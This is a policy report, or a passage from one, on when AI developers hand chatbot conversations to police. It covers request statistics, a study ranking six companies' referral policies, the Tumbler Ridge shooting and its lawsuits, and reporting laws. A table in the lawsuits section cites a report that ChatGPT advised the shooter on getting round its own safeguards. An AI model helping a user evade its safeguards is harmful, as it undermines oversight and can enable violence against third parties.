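The law has changed less than companies' practices have. Companies must now preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days, which gives slow investigations more time. Since December 2025, NCMEC has also had to pass on any supplemental data in a report, though companies still decide what to include.

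### OpenAI's new child safety tools

In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that other organisations can use for free. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced it alongside new ChatGPT warnings, guidance for developers and support for investigators. Unlike hash-matching, the classifier can find images nobody has catalogued, and it separately flags images that may be AI-generated.

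OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The arithmetic is simple. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 30 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still catch about 30. A flag would then be right 58% of the time instead of 30%. (The 30 is invented, but the near-doubling follows from OpenAI's estimate.)

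Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The first figure measures confirmed CSAM and the second measures bans, so they do not show that the classifier worked better at fal.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation can get the classifier only if it can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST makes free safety software that does both. If many small companies adopt the classifier, NCMEC will probably receive more reports, and someone will probably mistake the increase for a rise in abuse.

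When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and points them to specialist help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. If the user persists, OpenAI may restrict the account for longer, close it or report the user to the authorities.

### Government requests for user data

OpenAI counts emergency requests separately from ordinary government requests, which it divides by what the authority wants. Non-content requests seek details such as a name, email address or payment record, and content requests seek what the user typed, uploaded or received. OpenAI published these figures for July to December 2025, to which the disclosure rates are added here:

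| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Disclosure rate | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 65% | 307 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 83% | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed content in a larger share of cases than it did less sensitive data, such as billing addresses. One likely reason is that a content request needs a warrant, so a judge has usually reviewed it before OpenAI does.

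Only one of the ten emergency requests succeeded, and ten requests are too few to establish much. By a standard statistical calculation, that result is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. OpenAI does not explain why the other nine failed. Its policy requires officers to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for a warrant and show how the data would prevent the harm. Some requests may have fallen short of this, and others may have concerned accounts that OpenAI could not find.

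Government requests to OpenAI for data are growing quickly. In the second half of 2024, the company received 57 non-content requests, 13 content requests and one emergency request. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 non-content, 146 content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Non-content and emergency requests had nearly tripled from the previous six months, and content requests had nearly doubled. The page does not show how many of the 2026 requests led to disclosure, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI became more or less willing to comply.

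These tables also omit most of the user data that reaches the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC about 870 child safety reports for every content request it received from a government. Many of those reports may concern the same users, and some contain little information, but anyone who read only the request figures would badly underestimate how often OpenAI shares user data.

### Comparing companies' request figures

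Anthropic uses the same three categories and adds a fourth for preservation requests, in which an agency asks the company to keep data while the agency seeks a warrant. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven of them (35%). It received two content requests and provided data for both. It received seven preservation requests and no emergency requests. OpenAI also accepts preservation requests, but its table has no row for them.

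The companies' account figures are not comparable. Anthropic counted every account named in non-content requests (55), whether or not it disclosed any data, while OpenAI counted only the accounts whose data it disclosed (307).

Disclosure rates also depend on how a company counts requests that are rejected and resubmitted. Suppose a company rejects a detective's subpoena as too broad, then provides data in response to a narrower one. Apple counts the rejected and amended requests separately, so its disclosure rate would be 50%. A company that counted them as one request would report 100%. OpenAI's published definitions do not cover this situation.

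Microsoft requires a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content, or their local equivalents, much as OpenAI does. Its disclosures have separate sections for law enforcement, national security and civil authorities. As with its child abuse reports, a total for all of Microsoft's products would not show how often governments requested conversations with an AI.

Location can also affect the figures. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, so a French detective who wants these users' data must generally obtain an Irish order through diplomatic or other government channels. This may discourage some requests.

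Figures for national security requests are the least informative, because US law lets companies publish only ranges. OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, so the true number could be zero or could exceed the 224 ordinary non-content requests. Anthropic publishes a narrower range, 0 to 99, but it covers the whole of 2024 and came out after a year's delay.

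## When do AI developers report a user to the police unasked?

In a proactive referral, a company reports a user to the police without first receiving a request for the user's data. The company is the first to suspect the user, because of something the user typed to a chatbot. US law lets companies make such disclosures in an emergency but does not require them to. Users can learn a developer's own rules for these referrals only from what it publishes.

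*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) compares the published rules of six US companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI explains how a flagged conversation reaches the police.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI set out its process in April 2026, two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It has four steps:

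1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff review the flag. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for closer examination.
3. A limited number of cases, those with signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm", get a deeper investigation. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, which OpenAI does not publish.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

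When OpenAI bans a user for violence, it usually doesn't notify the police. The user can appeal the ban, but OpenAI mentions no way to contest a police referral.

OpenAI has broadened its test since August 2025, when it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it "may refer" cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026, "may refer" had become "notify", and "serious physical harm" had become "harm". The April notice also allows a referral when the user has not specified the target, means or timing of an attack. In February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had already loosened its criteria in this way, according to Cheon and colleagues. It had not reported the user in that case because it had found no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI still requires the threat to be imminent but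 does not explain how staff can judge this when the user has given no time.

### Users who may harm themselves

In the same August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy. About three weeks later, in September, OpenAI's chief executive announced an exception for teenagers in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* that it was still working out when and how to do this.

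For adults, the August statement apparently still holds. Cheon and colleagues inferred that it was in force in October 2026 because the April notice did not mention a change, but the word "currently" in the statement left OpenAI free to change this policy. Their analysis did not include Altman's post, so their finding that OpenAI keeps self-harm cases away from the police is overstated for teenagers.

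An adult ChatGPT user can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT first warns the user that this may happen. A small trained team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. The contact receives no transcript. Parents with linked accounts may get alerts about serious self-harm concerns, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. Since July 2026, they have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026).

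OpenAI therefore describes what it would send to a friend more precisely than what it would send to the police. Meta is similar. It promises that a person will check every flagged chat before Meta alerts a teenager's parents, but makes no such promise about referrals to the police. Cheon and colleagues reasonably conclude that both companies could be just as specific about the police.

### What the other companies allow themselves to do

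The other five companies' published policies mostly give them broad permission to report users. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". Its consumer terms go further and let it report a user's inputs, outputs or actions to the police "at our sole discretion".

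Meta lists seven situations in which it may share information with the police and others, ranging from unauthorised use of its products to emergencies such as a risk of death. It also says it may contact the police "based on our assessment", but doesn't explain who makes that assessment.

Microsoft says in its questions and answers about government requests that it sometimes discloses "limited information" without a formal request, to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It may also report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers, even if no one's life is in danger.

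Google may share personal information outside the company to protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public. xAI has a similar clause for its Grok chatbot. Neither clause names the police as a recipient, so a user could read it without realising that the police might receive a conversation.

A company can also be more careful than these documents show. In September 2026, a woman in Florida was arrested soon after Anthropic reported threats she had typed to Claude. Staff had reviewed the messages first, according to press accounts cited by Cheon and colleagues. But none of the Anthropic documents they studied shows that a person decides whether to report a user.

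### Eight criteria for a justified referral

To judge these policies, Cheon and colleagues started from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, passing on information violates people's privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared it. For example, patients expect a doctor to discuss their test results with a specialist but not with their employer. If the recipient, the kind of information or the conditions of sharing change, someone has to justify the new way of sharing it.

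A conversation that began as a request for an answer from a chatbot can become evidence against the user through steps that may each look small. Software scans the conversation for danger, staff read it, the developer refers it to the police, and prosecutors may use it in court.

The paper assumes that companies should use conversations only to respond to the user, and must justify any other use. It acknowledges that this is a value judgement rather than a finding about what users expect. Someone who started by giving public safety more weight could well end up with looser criteria.

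They then looked at three sets of US rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm. These were the health privacy rules known as HIPAA, the emergency provisions of the Stored Communications Act (which covers services such as email), and California's rules for psychotherapists. With some additions of their own, this gave them eight criteria:

| Criterion | Strength |
|---|---|
| 1. The case involves serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
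| 2. The harm is imminent | Presumptive |
| 3. It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| 4. A person decides, based on facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts count | Required |
| 5. Only risks to others go to the police, and self-harm cases go elsewhere | Recommended |
| 6. The company discloses what types of information it passes on, and passes on only what is necessary | Required |
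| 7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user for it | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. The company publishes its criteria and procedures, and tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed | Publishing required, telling the user recommended |

To be justified, a referral must meet every required criterion. It must also meet every presumptive criterion, unless it falls under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. The recommended criteria give users more protection, but a referral can be justified without meeting them.

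The strength of a criterion depends partly on how many of the three sets of rules include it. All three require serious harm and a judgement based on facts or good faith, so both criteria are classed as required. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is classed as presumptive.

All three sets of rules require imminence in some form, but the paper makes it a presumptive rather than a strict requirement, because a strict one would miss a user who has bought a gun for an attack but not yet chosen a date. Under its proposal, a company could report this user if a person had confirmed from the context that the user intended to carry out the attack and realistically could.

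Under these criteria, a company should not report a user who writes "I want to kill them" in an angry outburst, with no sign of means, timing or preparation. If a user threatens to kill his family and then himself, the company should report the threat against his family and handle the risk of suicide through crisis support. It should pass on only the part of the conversation that concerns the danger.

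The paper adds human review and publication of the facts that decide whether a user is reported, neither of which the three sets of rules require. The paper's reasons are that software makes mistakes, an arrest is hard to undo, and users cannot contest a decision if they do not know what it rests on. A company could reply that a would-be attacker who knew which facts mattered would leave them out. Under the paper's proposal, companies would publish only the kinds of fact they consider, such as target, means and timing, and not the detection algorithm, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

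### How the six companies compare

Three of the study's four authors separately evaluated 27 public documents, including privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and reports on government requests. They made eight judgements about each company, or 48 in all. They left out criterion 7, which only a state can meet, and split criterion 8 into its two parts. In simplified form, these were the results:

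| Do the company's documents do this? | OpenAI | Microsoft | Meta | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit referrals to risks to life or physical safety | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Limit referrals to imminent risks | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Require an identifiable target | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| State that a person decides | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
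| Set out which facts decide a referral | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Keep self-harm cases from the police | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Name the types of information passed on | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit the amount of information | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Describe the situations that lead to a referral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explain that detection and review can lead to a referral | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
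| Promise to tell the user afterwards | No | No | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI has the best results by a wide margin, but even OpenAI does not disclose which facts decide a referral, which is part of a required criterion. Taken literally, the study therefore implies that none of the six companies can currently justify any referral, even one that prevents a murder. The study does not draw this conclusion, but the implication suggests that "required" is too strong a word for a rule about what a company publishes, however useful the rule may be.

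The last row means that users are more likely to hear about a disclosure that the police requested than about one that the company initiated. Five of the six companies, all except xAI, have a policy of telling users when a government requests their data. Google and Meta also promise to tell users after an emergency has passed, if they delayed notice because of it. But no company extends its notice policy to its own referrals.

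### A narrow notice and a broad policy

OpenAI's good results depend on its April 2026 safety notice taking precedence over its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026. In the policy, OpenAI reserves the right to share data with governments to protect its rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. The sharing clause also appears outside the United States, with the same opening words in a Korean version of the policy (OpenAI, 2026).

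Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he is going to burn down an empty warehouse tonight. If OpenAI's staff believe nobody will be hurt, the notice gives them no clear reason to call the police. The privacy policy still lets them report him, because arson is a crime.

Cheon and colleagues at first gave a general document precedence over one specifically about referrals. Under that rule, all three evaluators agreed that OpenAI had not limited referrals to imminent risks or to risks to life and safety. They then reversed the rule, so that the specific document took precedence, and reassessed the seven affected judgements using the same OpenAI documents. This time, all three agreed that OpenAI had limited referrals in both ways.

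The change of rule also helped Microsoft, which gets credit for limiting the information it passes on only if its questions and answers take precedence over its privacy statement. If the general documents take precedence, no company limits referrals by severity or imminence, or limits how much information it passes on. Under either rule, OpenAI is the only company to disclose that a person decides and how a case reaches the police, and none of the six requires an identifiable target, publishes the facts that decide a referral or promises to tell the user.

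Even with the notice put ahead of the privacy policy, the study gives OpenAI slightly too much credit. OpenAI writes that it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible, but not that it does so only then. Both documents could therefore be accurate if OpenAI always reports imminent threats and sometimes reports other things. The notice is probably the better guide to what usually happens, but neither document does much to limit when OpenAI might report a user.

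The paper suggests adding a sentence to the privacy policy to explain that referrals of conversations follow the safety notice. This would take a company very little effort if the notice already describes the company's practice. The paper accepts that companies probably have reasons to stay vague, since nobody can list every danger in advance, narrow rules might miss a real attack, and companies want to limit their liability.

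### How reliable is the comparison?

The evaluators all agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, or 85%. They agreed every time on five of the eight questions, such as whether companies promise to tell users afterwards, because these left little to interpret. On the other three questions, which covered severity, advance notice and the information passed on, they all agreed on only 11 of 18 judgements. They settled the other seven by majority.

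They also used the same guidelines, so their agreement shows, as they acknowledge, that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right. The reversal on OpenAI shows how much the guidelines matter. Independent evaluators could check whether the wording supports the ratings, but they would still have to choose which document comes first.

A few other results depend on interpretation. Anthropic's policy on government requests includes an exception for emergencies that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". The evaluators read this as covering only responses to requests, but it could also cover referrals. Microsoft's questions and answers apply to the whole company, but the documents don't establish that they cover its Copilot chatbot. If they don't cover Copilot, Microsoft loses its credit for limiting information. If Meta's "assessment" means a decision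 by its specialist teams, then Meta, like OpenAI, states that people decide.

The study covers only US companies at one point in time, and the documents are uneven. It found no law enforcement policy for xAI and did not review the version of Grok inside the social network X. Its main limitation is that it used only public documents, so the table shows which company has explained itself best, not which one makes the best decisions.

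Most of the paper's recommendations follow from its criteria. Companies should send the police only relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify someone, and the police should use legal process to get anything more. Companies should tell the user once the danger has passed, and record their reasons if they delay. Legislatures should require a judge's review before anyone uses a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

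The paper also argues that vague rules may discourage people from asking a chatbot for help. Its evidence concerns government surveillance. For example, people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US spying in 2013. The paper admits that this is only an analogy. Some chatbot users might plausibly react the same way, but a clear rule could frighten them too, if it made them realise for the first time that staff might read what they write.

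### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The figure cannot include child abuse reports, because OpenAI filed about 21,000 of those a month in the first half of 2026.

In the same six months, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations. If the pace of requests has not changed much, OpenAI now contacts the police about possible violence more often than governments make such requests.

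The number is hard to interpret because OpenAI disclosed little else about the referrals. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, and it gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether its looser criteria have led to more referrals.

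OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports. One was about a farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began on about 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter in question.

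The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators what the farmer had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, OpenAI shared less of his data, broadly as Cheon and colleagues recommend. But investigators may find it harder to tell a plan from fiction without the replies, so sharing less does not always protect the user.

The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Two cases, one still in dispute, are weak evidence about the effect of 200 referrals, but they show that referrals can have serious consequences for the people concerned, in one case on another continent.

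The usual transparency reports are a poor source of comparable figures from other companies. Cheon and colleagues included five companies' reports on government requests in their study, because a company that disclosed its own referrals would probably do so there, but they report no referral counts for any of the five. They also cite a 2026 paper by Christakis, who noted that the criteria, volumes and error rates of such referrals remain largely undisclosed.

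OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", according to Rijo, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

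## Where should the threshold for reporting a user lie, and should the law set it?

A developer that decides for itself when to call the police may fail to report a user who goes on to kill, or may send armed officers to the home of someone who was never going to hurt anyone. Two recent cases are now cited as examples of these mistakes, although much about both is still disputed.

### Tumbler Ridge

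In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and decided to ban it but not to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a police referral.

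On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. After her name became public, it discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

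Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the attack and left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister threatened legislation. OpenAI then said in O'Leary's letter of 26 February that it had already loosened its referral criteria and would refer the same account if discovered today. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

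OpenAI already knew what the user had done when it made the statement about the old account, so the statement is weak evidence of how staff would have applied the new criteria in June 2025. The letter is also vague about when the criteria changed. It dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked for the exact timing. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, it could have reviewed its recent bans and found this one. In March, Canada's AI minister told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to do a similar check by reassessing every message the company had flagged in the past year, as Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).

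### The lawsuits

In the spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. Victims and their families sued the company in California. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits around the start of September, and British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for them because it had walked away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

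British Columbia filed its own suit in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, accusing OpenAI of negligence. The province argues that a single phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had also refused the province's request for the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

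The main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| The user described scenarios involving gun violence | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| Staff debated whether to call the police | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| Reviewers recommended a referral and management refused | British Columbia alleges it |
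| A call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack | British Columbia alleges it |
| ChatGPT advised the user on getting round its safeguards | The magazine Mother Jones reported it |
| ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times | OpenAI asserts it in a court filing |

No court has tested British Columbia's allegations. If the province's account of the reviewers is right, the people who read the messages thought the police should know, and the failure had more to do with management than with detection. The claim about the phone call is harder to prove because it depends on what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

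OpenAI's figure of 1,800 refusals suggests that ChatGPT often declined to help, and OpenAI adds that the chatbot recommended professional help more than 500 times. That supports the company's case, but the refusals also gave it many chances to notice a pattern. How much OpenAI should have noticed depends partly on how many of the refusals came before the ban and how many also raised an alert for staff.

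The public may soon be able to judge some of this, because on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations sealed as a whole and told the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December with narrow redactions. The parties must still settle how much of the full chat logs will stay secret. On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

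### A threat typed to Claude

According to an arrest report, a woman in Florida told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, and human reviewers read them and reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, according to Constantin's *You are never truly anonymous* (2026). The sheriff says she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

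She faces a second-degree felony charge under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism. Her arraignment was due on 2 November, and the press does not appear to have reported the outcome. The law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so her lawyer might argue that she never meant anyone to read hers, although Anthropic's reviewers did.

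This has not yet been proven a false alarm. The report would have been hard to withhold, because she had named a target and mentioned a weapon, and Anthropic could not check whether she meant it. Tom's Hardware, which Constantin cites, counted hers as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That count covers only cases that became public, and OpenAI alone made over 200 referrals between July and September.

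An earlier case shows why explicit threats are an imperfect guide to danger. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself moments before the explosion, which injured seven bystanders. *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off, and where he could get supplies on his route. The questions quoted there contain no threat, so a rule that looked only for stated intentions would have missed him, even though it would have flagged the woman who kept a diary.

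OpenAI found those messages only because an investigator searched for his name after the police identified him. It then set up an internal channel to alert staff to worrying activity, and its monitoring flagged the Tumbler Ridge account that June.

### What US law allows

The main US law on the privacy of stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the contents of those communications, with some exceptions. One exception lets a company give content to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception is optional, so a company does not break the Act by staying silent.

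Congress wrote the Act with services such as email in mind, where a company carries messages between two people. A chatbot's developer runs the system that the user is writing to. In the December ruling on the chat logs, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI could not itself consent to disclosure. Consent matters because another exception allows disclosure if a party to the communication agrees to it.

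The ruling does not settle the question, because it concerned the sealing of court documents and was based on OpenAI's failure to prove its point. If a later court decided that the Act does not cover chatbots, developers would still have no duty to report anyone, but the Act would no longer limit what they may report. Users would then depend more on the companies' privacy policies, most of which are very broad.

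### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

The plaintiffs therefore need another source for the duty, and the best-known candidate comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist did not warn her or name her to anyone outside the university, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them, telling the police or taking some other step.

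OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty". The ruling rested on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist sees perhaps a few dozen patients, is trained to assess them and can ask follow-up questions, whereas OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. California has since narrowed therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. If OpenAI is right that it saw no specific plan in June 2025, it might escape liability even under the rule for therapists.

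The comparison still has some force, because OpenAI does more than carry messages. It chose to monitor conversations for violence, its staff read this user's messages, and it now has mental health experts assess difficult cases. That makes it harder to argue that such a company bears no more responsibility than a phone company.

A duty to report that begins when staff read a message would give companies a reason to read fewer messages. If the duty also covered what a company should have known, companies could not avoid it by reading less, but they would have a reason to report almost anything.

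*Tarasoff* also shows the limits of referring someone to the police. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student, thought he seemed rational and let him go.

### Europe's duty to report

EU law already imposes the kind of reporting duty that US law lacks. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. If the service cannot tell which member state is concerned, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where it is based or has its legal representative.

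This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because suspicion is enough and the crime need not be imminent. Article 18 does not cover suicide and self-harm unless a crime is involved, which roughly matches OpenAI's policy for adults.

It is hard to decide who has to comply. A hosting service stores information provided by its users at their request. Social networks, web hosts and cloud storage plainly qualify, and the article has no exemption for small firms. A chatbot stores its users' conversations but also writes the replies, and lawyers disagree about how far the definition covers chatbots. Anthropic treats only parts of Claude.ai as falling under the Act. A European user's threat might therefore trigger the duty if they posted it on a forum but not if they typed it to a chatbot.

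Article 18 does not require anyone to search for threats, since the Act separately forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

### Canada's bill

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, is the main legislative response to Tumbler Ridge so far. If a user told a chatbot that they intended to kill or seriously injure someone, or that they had suicidal thoughts, the service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct them to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines could be higher.

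Bill C-34 would not require companies to call the police. Instead, according to DLA Piper, they would publish their policies and internal statistics in a "digital safety plan". They would have to disclose each report of harmful content or behaviour and how they dealt with it, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Much would depend on that guidance, because the bill as introduced would have let OpenAI decide whether to contact the RCMP about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. If she had expressed an intention to kill, the bill would have required ChatGPT to point her to a crisis line, but OpenAI asserts that ChatGPT recommended professional help to her hundreds of times anyway.

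The bill must still pass the House of Commons and the Senate, and the regulations that fill in the details could take years. After several days of debate in October, the Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). The responsible minister, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there. Amendments now look likely, judging by the title of MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

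Similarly, nearly a dozen US states have recently passed laws that require "companion chatbots" to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. A California bill analysed by the State Assembly would extend this to users who express an intent to harm others. The chatbot would first warn them and refer them to 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

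### What a lower threshold would cost

Legislators who wanted to go further would have to choose a threshold. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult.

Suppose a developer's staff review 100,000 accounts a year for signs of violence, and 20 of those users will go on to attempt a serious attack. The developer could report users under any of three rules:

| Threshold for a report | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Other users reported | Reports that concern an attacker |
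|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a credible and imminent plan | 6 | 14 | 200 | 1 in 34 |
| Middle: a real risk of violence, even with no target, means or date | 12 | 8 | 2,000 | 1 in 168 |
| Low: any reasonable suspicion | 18 | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,112 |

Under the middle rule, staff wrongly report 2,000 people. That is only 2% of the users who pose no threat, but those users outnumber the attackers by about 5,000 to one. Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare, which is known as the base-rate problem.

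Each time the threshold is lowered, the number of false reports for each additional attacker caught also rises. Moving from the strict rule to the middle one catches six more attackers but adds 1,800 false reports, or 300 for each attacker. Moving from the middle rule to the low one catches another six, with 3,000 false reports for each. Someone could reasonably accept 300 unnecessary police visits to give the police a chance of stopping one attack, but not 3,000.

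A report helps only if the police can act on it. Suppose they can properly investigate 3,000 reports a year and stop half of the attackers they investigate. They would stop three attacks under the strict rule and six under the middle one. Under the low rule, they would receive about 20,000 reports. If they had to choose which ones to investigate at random, they would on average investigate fewer than three of the 18 attackers and stop one or two attacks, fewer than under the strict rule.

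But if the developer ranked its reports by seriousness, the police could start with the most serious and do at least as well as under the middle rule. So a low threshold need not overwhelm the police, provided the reports are good enough to rank.

Nobody outside the companies can fill in this table with real numbers. Even OpenAI's count of referrals leaves out any dangerous users whom its staff reviewed and decided not to report.

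### Should companies have to report?

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants a law modelled on the rules for banks. US banks must tell the Treasury about transactions they suspect are linked to crime. They file millions of these suspicious-activity reports a year and are not allowed to tell the customer. Marple argues that the police, rather than a company's employees, should decide which threats are credible. He also thinks OpenAI is reluctant to volunteer evidence that might make its product look bad, such as a conversation showing that the chatbot helped with a shooting.

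Companies do have a conflict of interest, since handing over such a conversation can badly damage them, as the Tumbler Ridge cases show. But banks report to a specialised agency that can search and compare millions of records. A similar system for chatbots would need its own clearing house, like NCMEC for child abuse reports. Without one, unsorted reports would go straight to the police, much as they would under the low threshold in the example, and even NCMEC's reports often overwhelm the police.

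Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, similarly warns in The Star's article that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

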